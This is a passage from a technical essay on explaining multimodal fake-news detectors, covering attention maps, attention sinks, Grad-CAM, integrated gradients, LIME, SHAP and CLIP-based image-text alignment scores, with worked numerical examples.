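where $a$ holds the ordinary attention weights and $A$ is a matrix they describe as scalar. If $A$ contains the same number everywhere, it has no effect, since softmax ignores constants. Applied to the weights for "flood", the formula gives 0.17 for the water, 0.25 for the street and 0.29 each for the sign and the sky.

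The order has flipped, as intended, but the high weights don't identify a contradiction. The sky gets a high weight because it has little to do with the word "flood", and it would get one in an honest photograph too. A patch can be unlike a word because it conflicts with the word or because it shows something else, and in most pictures the second reason is far more common. The inverse weights are also nearly flat. Ordinary weights lie between 0 and 1, so here too no patch can get more than 2.7 times the weight of another.

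This may not affect accuracy, because later layers can learn to use the inverse features in ways that no map would show. When Zhang and colleagues removed inverse attention between image and text, accuracy on Weibo fell from 93.6% to 90.8%, a difference of about 26 of the 942 test posts. On GossipCop, a dataset of celebrity news, it fell only from 90.1% to 89.8%, or about 5 of 1,569 posts. They include no attention maps, so they don't claim to explain individual verdicts this way. But a map from a detector built to find inconsistency doesn't necessarily show where the inconsistency is.

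A third design uses readers' comments to guide the attention. In *User Comment-Guided Cross-Modal Attention for Interpretable Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2025), the comments supply the queries, and the pictures and article text supply the keys and values. If several readers dispute a chart, the detector can give the chart more weight. This seems sensible, since commenters sometimes know things the post doesn't contain, such as where a photograph was first published.

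The maps appear to come from a single vaccine story with three comments. For "vaccine", "efficacy" and "95%", the attention falls mainly on a data chart, with a highest weight of 0.90. For "clinical" and "trial", it falls on a laboratory scene, with weights of 0.80 and 0.70. One comment has a weight of 0.75 on "efficacy", another has 0.70 on "95%", and the third has 0.60 on "phase 3". The researchers regard these maps as validation of the detector's alignment. The alignment does look right, but they didn't test whether changing the weights would change the verdict. Their other experiments, which remove components or add noise, measure only accuracy.

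There are some reasons to doubt that this detector's comment maps explain much about its verdict. Training penalizes concentrated attention on comments, so how spread out a map looks depends partly on the penalty. The final probability is a weighted average in which the branch that uses the comments has a weight of only 0.2, while the image-text branch has 0.8. The detector also gives each comment an importance score, but it computes this from the comment's similarity to the article, its estimated credibility and its timing. A comment can therefore score 0.92, the highest of the three, without having changed the verdict.

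### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers who work on text argued about whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the results, and a classifier uses it to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

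For the first point, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. On film reviews, attention's correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings) was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was close to 0.1 for both. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the correlations were weak in large part because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer. Fused image-text detectors also mix their inputs.

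The tested task closest to image-text detection asks the network to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using the second sentence to guide its attention over the first. The correlation between attention and the effect of leaving words out was about 0.44, higher than for the film reviews but still modest. Even with the simpler encoder, attention's correlation with gradients was only 0.53 to 0.59.

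To test the second point, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that put most of it on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006. In most of their datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts. The main exception was the hospital records of patients the network classified as diabetic. In these records, a few words determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them changes it.

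The weights can matter so little because, if two positions hold the same information, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the average. For example, after a recurrent network has read a whole review, many positions contain some version of "this is negative".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A network computes its attention with trained parameters, and Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. With that much freedom, finding alternative weights is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that any actual network would produce them.

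Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one). On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights work just as well, we can't learn much from swapping the weights, and there is little reason to show anyone the attention map. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For diabetes records without the diagnosis, attention varied a lot even when no one tried to manipulate it.

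Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using attention as different as possible. The networks succeeded, although the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such network scored as well as the original (0.906 against 0.902) with clearly different attention. So the core of the original claim held under the stricter test, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge.

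They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's attention and only 0.700 with attention from a network trained to imitate it. The original network's attention had evidently given more weight to words useful for judging a review, while the imitator's mostly had not.

I read the two papers as compatible. The simple classifier shows that normal attention contains real information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original network's prediction depended on those words. The imitating networks show that the same predictions can come with quite different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone who wants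 a single true explanation. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leaving words out are not ground truth.

Neither paper tested images, so the numbers don't apply to fake-news detectors, but the equal-weights test can still be used. It takes few resources and involves training the detector with equal attention on every patch to see whether accuracy falls. Yadav and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they removed the whole block, including the step that multiplies text and image embeddings. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing that step rather than the weights shown in the map.

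### Image tokens that attract attention for no visible reason

In large vision-language models, attention maps can highlight parts of an image that are unrelated to the word in question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, drew attention maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model of this type. Some of the bright patches were relevant to the word, such as the bird for "bird". Others, mostly in the background, were bright in the same places whatever the word was, including "knife" and "cup".

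Kang and colleagues call these patches visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models. Those models give large weights to commas, line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. Sink tokens have extremely large values in a few fixed entries of their embeddings. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, the same as in the language model it builds on. Researchers can therefore identify sinks by checking these entries instead of judging by eye which patches look irrelevant.

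To test whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the sinks. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. They also measured how much each token adds to the text positions, using both the values and the weights, and found that sinks add much less than other image tokens. The sinks are like the patch in the four-patch example that has a large weight but a small value.

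If the sky in the flood photograph is a sink, a map for "this morning" would be bright there, and a moderator could easily decide that the model had compared the light or the weather with the time of day. That explanation is plausible but may have no basis. A simple precaution is to draw the map for several unrelated words and distrust any patch that is bright in all of them.

Kang and colleagues also found that some attention weights affect the model's answers. They moved weight from the sinks to the other image tokens, but only in heads that already put most of their image attention on non-sink patches. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did the same in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored 0. Heads evidently function differently, so this is another reason to be wary of maps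 that average over them.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding beyond sinks. It sorted the image tokens entering several vision-language models into three groups: sinks, "dead" tokens that attract little attention and have little influence, and "alive" tokens that carry information about the particular image. Only about 60% were alive. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B left its average score across several kinds of benchmark practically unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7 before.

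Researchers disagree about whether sink tokens that arise earlier, in the image encoder, store a summary of the whole picture. Fan and colleagues doubt it, because the tokens were almost identical across 1,000 different images and the model did just as well without them. Their benchmarks didn't include fake-news detection, where a rough overall impression of a picture might be more useful, so I think the question is still open. It makes little difference to someone reading a map, since on either view the brightness of such a patch is unrelated to what the patch shows.

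Sinks also affect the total attention on the image. When Fan and colleagues removed the sinks that form inside the language model, the attention on those sinks moved to sink tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's question). The image's share of attention fell, but the model performed as well as before. Measured shares, such as the 54.4% that Wu and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image tokens, may therefore include attention that does not affect the answer.

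## Heatmaps from gradients and from altering the input

Unlike attention maps, gradient and perturbation methods start from the score that determines the detector's verdict. Gradient methods use calculus to find how small changes in the input or in the detector's internal numbers would affect the score. Perturbation methods hide parts of the post, run the detector again and record how the score changes.

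### Grad-CAM

Many detectors process the photograph with a convolutional network, an image encoder that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter detects a pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever that pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines these feature maps into one heatmap, weighting each map by its effect on the verdict.

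They first run the post through the network and pick a class, such as "fake". Then they compute the gradient of that class's score $y^c$ (taken before the softmax) with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map gives that map a single weight, $\alpha_k^c$. The last step adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

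$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the encoder has two feature maps for the flood photograph. One responds to water and has the value 2 on the water patch and 1 on the wet street. The other responds to lettering and has the value 3 on the shop sign. If their weights for "fake" are 0.5 and −0.4, the totals are 1 for the water, 0.5 for the street and −1.2 for the shop sign. ReLU then removes the shop sign from the map, although it had the largest effect. In a detector with a single score, the score for "real" is the negative of the score for "fake". Negating the score also negates the weights, so the map for "real" highlights only the shop sign. It makes sense to draw both maps.

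Attention maps don't offer this choice of class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues' maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, gave almost the same picture for both classes.

The maps are coarse, however. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A map can show that the sign mattered but not which letters. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen the map by multiplying it by one from guided backpropagation, but the fine detail then comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes.

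Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to visual question answering, where the network takes a picture and a text, as a fake-news detector does. The text gets no heatmap of its own, but it can change the picture's heatmap because the gradient passes back through the fusion component. Swapping the caption is therefore a quick way to test whether a detector does more than add a text score to an image score. If it only adds them, the gradient with respect to the image doesn't depend on the text, and the heatmap stays the same whatever the caption. If the heatmap changes, the detector must combine the two inputs in some other way. An unchanged heatmap is weaker evidence, since averaging the gradients and dropping negative values can both hide a change.

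### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in the input, and this response can be close to zero when a detector is very confident. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example. A network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would seem irrelevant, even though it is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, toning down one word of a lurid caption might not change a detector's verdict, even if the detector reached that verdict because of the sensational wording.

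Their solution is to add up gradients along the way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For the flood post, the reference might be a black image with all the word embeddings set to zero. The method creates a series of inputs between the two, so that the photograph gradually brightens and the embeddings grow to full size. It computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by how far each input value has moved:

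$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and $x$ changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which correctly matches the change in the output.

The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the detector's probability of "fake" is 0.88 for the post and 0.50 for the reference, the attributions for the words and pixels add up to 0.38. Attention weights lack this property because they add up to 1 regardless of the verdict. Completeness also makes calculation errors visible. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.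 They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

The heatmap depends heavily on the choice of reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and has an output near zero. Black images meet this condition in object recognition, but an output near zero from a fake-news detector means a confident "real", and a blank post may not get that output. The formula also multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black reference, a pixel that is already black gets exactly zero, however the detector used it. If the flood photograph was taken at night, the dark water could be decisive and still be missing from the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues mention random noise as an alternative, but say that black may show edges more cleanly.

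Completeness also leaves open how to share the credit for an interaction. Suppose the caption names a city, the photograph shows a shop sign in a language nobody there uses, and the detector outputs 1 only if both are present. Then $F = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the name and the sign are present and 0 if they are absent. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the name and the sign get 0.5 each. If we add the name first, the output stays 0 until we add the sign, so the sign gets all the credit. If we add the sign first, the name gets it all. All three splits satisfy completeness because they add up to 1.

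Researchers have therefore looked for reasons to prefer the straight path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also satisfy completeness and the rest of the basic properties, except possibly symmetry, which requires equal credit for inputs with the same role. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that the original uniqueness proofs had counterexamples, and give new sets of conditions that only the straight path meets. Even if one accepts these conditions, the equal split can't distinguish a comparison from a simple sum, as with the place detector. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions.

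Integrated gradients can still expose a shortcut that involves one input. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the method showed that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards "yes/no question".

### Relevance across image and text

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep the attention weights but adjust them for their effect on the verdict. Their method also follows information from one modality to the other, which attention rollout in its original form doesn't do. In each layer they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, drop negative products and average over the heads:

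$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}$$

This partly corrects for ignoring value vectors. If $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention layer's output, then the gradient with respect to the weight on patch $j$ is $g \cdot v_j$, where $v_j$ is the patch's value vector. A patch with a large weight and a tiny value vector therefore gets little relevance, and most attention sinks should fade from the map.

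The method then keeps four tables of relevance, with a row for each position in the network and a column for each original token:

| Matrix | What it records | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| $R^{tt}$ | Relevance of each word to each text position | Identity matrix |
| $R^{ii}$ | Relevance of each patch to each image position | Identity matrix |
| $R^{ti}$ | Relevance of each patch to each text position | Zeros |
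| $R^{it}$ | Relevance of each word to each image position | Zeros |

The starting values reflect that every token at first contains only itself and nothing from the other modality. In a self-attention layer, where the tokens of modality $s$ attend to one another, the positions pass on whatever they have already absorbed, including information from the other modality $q$:

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar{A}R^{sq}$$

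In a cross-attention layer, where the tokens of $s$ attend to those of $q$, the updates are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar{R}^{ss})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{qs}.$$

The second of these covers information that passes from one modality to the other and back, for instance from a word to an image patch and back to the text. The bar over $R$ means that it has been corrected. Multiplying by gradients makes the values small, so Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, rescale each row to sum to 1, and add the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the information it has received from other tokens.

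Suppose a small detector has one cross-attention layer, in which the city's name attends to the shop sign with an adjusted weight of 0.3. No self-attention has come before, so the correction has no effect and the entry for this pair in $R^{ti}$ becomes 0.3. A self-attention layer over the text follows, in which the summary position attends to the city's name with an adjusted weight of 0.5. The name gets a relevance of 0.5 for the summary position, and the sign gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even though the summary position never attended to the picture. The classifier uses the summary position, so its row in $R^{tt}$ gives the heatmap over words and its row in $R^{ti}$ gives the heatmap over patches.

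Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about images. In LXMERT, a network with cross-attention, accuracy held up well after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. They also compared methods on an image-only transformer by removing the most relevant pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.3, rollout 20.1, raw attention 24.0 and Grad-CAM adapted to transformers 34.1. Grad-CAM's maps are specific to a class, but in this test they identified important pixels less well than raw attention did.

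Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* that these updates add the relevance a position receives to the relevance it already had, without considering which mattered more to the output. In their examples, treating the two equally scatters relevance over separate areas of the picture. They instead weight the two by gradients and report better results on question answering and captioning.

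A high entry elsewhere in $R^{ti}$, which has an entry for every pair of word and patch, only means that information from the patch reached the word's position and that the attention weights along the way favoured "fake". It doesn't show that the word and patch mismatch, because a detector could produce the same entry by using the word's position to pass on evidence from the picture, without comparing the picture with the word.

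### LIME and a small case

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. The best known is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels, and treats each superpixel and each word as a part that can be present or absent. It then creates thousands of altered posts by deleting random words and greying out random regions, and runs the detector on each. Finally it fits a simple model,

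$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises the squared difference between $g$ and the detector's output, with more weight on altered posts that are close to the original. The coefficient $\phi_j$ is the importance of part $j$, and LIME usually keeps only a handful of parts so that people can read the result.

Now take the flood post and hide only two parts, the city's name and the shop sign. The detector's score is 2 if both are visible, because the sign is in the wrong language for that city. With either part hidden there is nothing to compare, and the score is −1. If all four versions count equally, the best additive fit gives each part 1.5 and has a constant of −1.75:

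| Visible parts | Detector's score | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1.75 |
| City's name only | −1 | −0.25 |
| Shop sign only | −1 | −0.25 |
| Both | 2 | 1.25 |

The fit is wrong by 0.75 in every row. No other coefficients would fix this, because an additive model has to give the sign the same effect whether or not the name is visible, while in the detector the sign's effect is 3 with the name and 0 without it.

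For the same detector, the importance scores also depend on how much more weight LIME gives to altered posts closer to the original. If the complete post has a weight of 1, the versions with one part hidden 0.5 each, and the version with both hidden 0.1, each coefficient rises from 1.5 to 2.4. As the weight of the version with both hidden falls towards zero, each coefficient approaches 3.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how closely the explanation matches the detector on the altered posts and showing users the result. This is useful for fake-news detection because a poor match could be the first sign that the verdict depends on comparing the image with the text. They add that hiding regions can't explain a property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. The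 same would apply to compression traces throughout a recirculated photograph.

LIME works well for finding shortcuts that don't depend on a comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

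### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods all use an additive model of this form, and asked which coefficients it should have. They require the model to match the detector's output for the complete post, to give nothing to absent parts, and never to lower a part's score when a change to the detector increases that part's contribution. Only one set of coefficients meets all three conditions, the Shapley values from game theory:

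$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $M$ parts and $v(S)$ is the detector's score with only the parts in $S$ present. The formula measures how much part $i$ adds to every combination of the others, and averages the results over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In the small case, the sign adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the name, so it gets the average, 1.5. The name also gets 1.5. Adding both to the starting score of −1 gives 2.

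But a reader of this explanation would expect the post to score 0.5 without the sign, a 62% probability of "fake". The actual score is −1, or 27%, so hiding the sign reverses the verdict. SHAP meets its three conditions here but still misleads readers about what would happen if part of the post changed.

Wang and Wang's interaction score captures the difference. It is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3 for this detector and 0 for one that adds 1.5 for each part. Like LIME, their method only requires running the detector on masked inputs, so anyone who can already compute SHAP values can also compute the interaction.

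SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the full change in output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3, with a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because changing the other has no effect on the output along the path from the reference to the actual values. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. If a detector scored each post by the less suspicious of its caption and photograph, integrated gradients would credit only the less suspicious input, while SHAP would credit both.

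Exact Shapley values are rarely feasible to compute. A post with 10 words and 49 image regions has $2^{59}$ combinations, or nearly 600 quadrillion. Kernel SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, samples combinations and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that yield the Shapley values. Deep SHAP is faster because it works backwards through the network's components. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's approximations assume independent features and a linear model. Posts violate the first assumption, since people usually choose pictures related to their captions, and a detector that compares image and text violates the second.

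### Access, cost and repeatability

| Method | Access needed | Work per post | Same result on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | Yes, with the same reference and steps |
| Bimodal relevance | Attention weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
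| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs | Only with the same random masks |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | A sample of the $2^M$ combinations | Only with the same random masks |

For a detector behind a commercial interface, LIME and Kernel SHAP may be the only options. LIME can work even if the detector outputs only "fake" or "real" instead of a probability, but it will then miss any change too small to switch the label. Both methods take a lot of computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an image classifier in 2016. Hardware has improved since, but detectors have also grown. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced maps very similar to those made by covering up parts of the image, with orders of magnitude less computation.

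Gradient methods produce the same heatmap each time they are run on the same detector and post, because they involve no random sampling. The heatmap may still be wrong, and retraining the detector may change it. LIME alters the post at random, and two runs on a post with 59 parts will have almost no altered versions in common, so parts of similar importance can swap places in the ranking. Running LIME several times shows which differences in importance are large enough to take seriously.

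All five methods explain a chosen class. In a detector with two classes, the LIME, SHAP and integrated-gradients scores for "real" are the scores for "fake" with the signs reversed, so explaining the second class adds little. Grad-CAM and bimodal relevance discard negative contributions, so their map for the second class does add information. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, suspect that many existing methods respond too weakly to the choice of class, but consider Chefer and colleagues' method the most responsive of the earlier ones for vision transformers.

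There is less evidence on which method suits fake-news detection. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared three of the methods and concluded that SHAP gives detailed attributions, LIME gives simple ones, and integrated gradients is efficient for convolutional networks. But their detectors only processed text, so the comparison doesn't show how any of the methods handles a mismatch between image and text.

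### Three fake-news systems

In their review *Towards Smart Fake News Detection Through Explainable AI*, Athira, Kumar and Chacko (2022) found no study that used visual features to explain fake-news verdicts. They seem to have overlooked at least one attempt. In *Attributional Analysis of Multi-Modal Fake News Detection Models*, Madhusudhan, Mahurkar and Nagarajan (2020) built detectors for GossipCop and for PolitiFact, a dataset of political news. One approach fused text embeddings from BERT or a related model with image features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and the other used visual attention. BERT with the full text of the article gave the best results. The researchers then used integrated gradients to attribute the detectors' outputs to particular inputs. In their abstract, they describe this as analysis of the models and mention no test of the attributions.

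*Explainable multilingual and multimodal fake-news detection* (2025) introduces HEMT-Fake, which combines more methods than any other system here. The detector takes text, images and a graph of publishers and users. Its explanations use attention at the level of words, sentences and modalities; Deep SHAP with 500 background examples; and LIME with 5,000 altered inputs. A verdict takes about 140 milliseconds, so running the 5,000 inputs one at a time would take nearly 12 minutes, although batching them would shorten this.

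The paper shows an attention heatmap over words and a chart of LIME and SHAP scores for words, but no heatmap over a picture. Fewer than a quarter of the 74,032 articles had a picture, since the data included about 22,000 images, at an average of 1.3 per illustrated article. The graph also matters, since precision fell by 5.8% without it, but a list of suspicious words can't show that the publisher made the detector more likely to label an article fake.

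The paper names two technical criteria for its explanations, agreement with the detector's output and stability when the input changes slightly, but the results it describes for them are human ratings. Five journalists judged 82% of the explanations "highly meaningful", compared with 63% for attention from a text-only model. In what appears to be a separate study, 12 participants, two of them professional journalists, rated 82% "meaningful" or better. They were asked whether the highlighted words were relevant, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful.

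Amri, Sallami and Aïmeur (2022), in *EXMULF*, took a different approach to mismatches. Their system combines ViLBERT, a network pretrained on images and text, with a separate measure of topic similarity between the image and text, and explains its output with LIME. They evaluated it on posts from Twitter and Weibo. Sallami's slides, *Fake News*, show the LIME output for one fake tweet, highlighting the influential image region in one figure and the influential words in another. The slides include no test of these explanations.

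The topic measure scores the relation between image and text, which the two heatmaps miss. For the flood post, though, the score would probably not raise suspicion, because the old photograph and the new caption are both about a flood.

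## Image-text alignment scores as a reason for the verdict

Heatmaps have trouble showing how a post's picture and caption relate, but an alignment score measures how well the two match with a single number. A moderator who reads "fake, image-text similarity 0.19" will probably take the low similarity as the reason for the verdict. That inference is correct only if the verdict depends on the score. Even then, low similarity is a good reason only if a poor match is evidence that a post is false.

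### How encoders learn a shared space

To compare a picture with a text, a detector needs embeddings from a shared space, where matching pictures and texts point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the product of the two embeddings by their lengths:

$$\cos(t,v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\|t\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose the caption's embedding is (1, 2, 2) and the flood photograph's is (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each has length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. If a photograph of an election rally has the embedding (2, −2, 1), its dot product with the caption's embedding is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so their cosine similarity is also 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

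Encoders trained separately on text and images don't share a space. CLIP's encoders do because of contrastive learning, which trains them to pick out the right caption for a picture from a group of candidates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, write out the loss. For a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, the encoders compare every picture with every text, which gives $N$ correct pairings and $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. A softmax turns picture $i$'s similarities into probabilities, and the loss is low when the correct text gets a high probability:

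$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_i,t_k)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{v\to t} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_{ii}$$

Swapping picture and text in the same calculation gives $L_{t\to v}$, and training minimises the average of the two losses. The temperature $\tau$, which starts at 0.07 and changes during training, controls how much small differences in cosine matter. At the starting temperature, if a picture has a cosine of 0.27 with its own caption and 0.19 with the only other caption, the correct caption has a probability of 0.76 and the picture's loss is 0.28. Widening the gap from 0.08 to 0.20 would raise the probability to 0.95 and reduce the loss to 0.06.

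CLIP is trained to score the right caption higher than the others, but the training sets no threshold for a match, because adding 0.5 to all the cosines would leave the loss unchanged. Even genuine news pairs get cosines of only about 0.3, so a reader who interprets the cosine as a percentage will mistake them for mismatches.

The loss also depends on which captions are in the batch. If only one mentions a flood, the encoders can match it to the flood photograph without learning to tell which flood the picture shows.

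### Scores that enter the verdict

FND-CLIP, the detector that Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2022) present in *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning*, computes text features, image features and fused features. It compares the post's CLIP cosine with the training average, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the fused features by that score. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the match is average for the training posts. Another component weights all three sets of features before the classifier uses them.

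Two real posts show how similarity affects the multiplier on the fused image-text features. One, about a glowing object in the sky, has a similarity score of 0.859, about 1.8 standard deviations above average. The component gives the post's fused features a weight of 0.467, so their multiplier is 0.859 × 0.467 ≈ 0.40, close to the 0.415 for the text. The other post, about refugees at a Budapest railway station, has a similarity score of 0.277. Its fused features get a multiplier of only 0.12, compared with 0.406 for the text.

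CAFE, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Modal Ambiguity Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, starts from the problem that the image and text can point to different verdicts. It represents each input as a probability distribution and measures how far the two distributions differ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

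For two bell curves of width 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so it is 0.5 if the centres are 1 apart and 4.5 if they are 3 apart. CAFE treats a large divergence as ambiguity and relies more on the fused features. FND-CLIP does roughly the opposite, giving less weight to the fused features when the cosine similarity is low. Divergence and cosine similarity are different measures, but a poorly matched post could easily get more weight on its fused features in CAFE and less in FND-CLIP.

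In both detectors, the match score changes how much certain features count. Those features may favour either verdict, so a low match doesn't push the verdict directly towards "fake". One could test whether the score mattered for a particular post by replacing it with an average score, keeping everything else fixed and rerunning the rest of the detector. Zhou, Ying and colleagues instead removed the whole fused branch and retrained. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Weibo, 0.6 on GossipCop and 3.9 on PolitiFact (about 4 of the 104 test articles). These drops combine the effects of losing the score and losing the fused features. Zhou, Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their detector's output can't explain why a post is fake or which elements are suspicious.

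The text that CLIP compares with the image can also differ from the original post. FND-CLIP translates Chinese posts into English with Google Translate and summarises long ones to fit CLIP's limit. If the summary drops the city's name, the similarity score can't reflect a conflict between that name and a shop sign in the image.

EM-FEND has a more readable score. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework*, extract names of people and places from the text and use commercial recognition software to find celebrities and landmarks in the picture. They then compare the names' embeddings. The score for people is

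$$x_{\text{person}} = \max_{t}\sum_{v} \rho(v)\cos(t,v),$$

where $t$ runs over the people named in the text, $v$ over those recognised in the picture, and $\rho(v)$ is the software's confidence. Similar formulas give scores for places and for the general context.

In one example, the text is about Dallas Jones, but the picture shows the arrest of the actor Cuba Gooding Jr. If the software recognises Gooding with a confidence of 0.9 and the two names have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the score is the product, 0.18. If the picture did show Jones, the names would match with a cosine similarity of 1, but the score would still be only 0.20 if the software recognised him with a confidence of 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that the picture shows the wrong person or that it is a blurry photograph of the right one.

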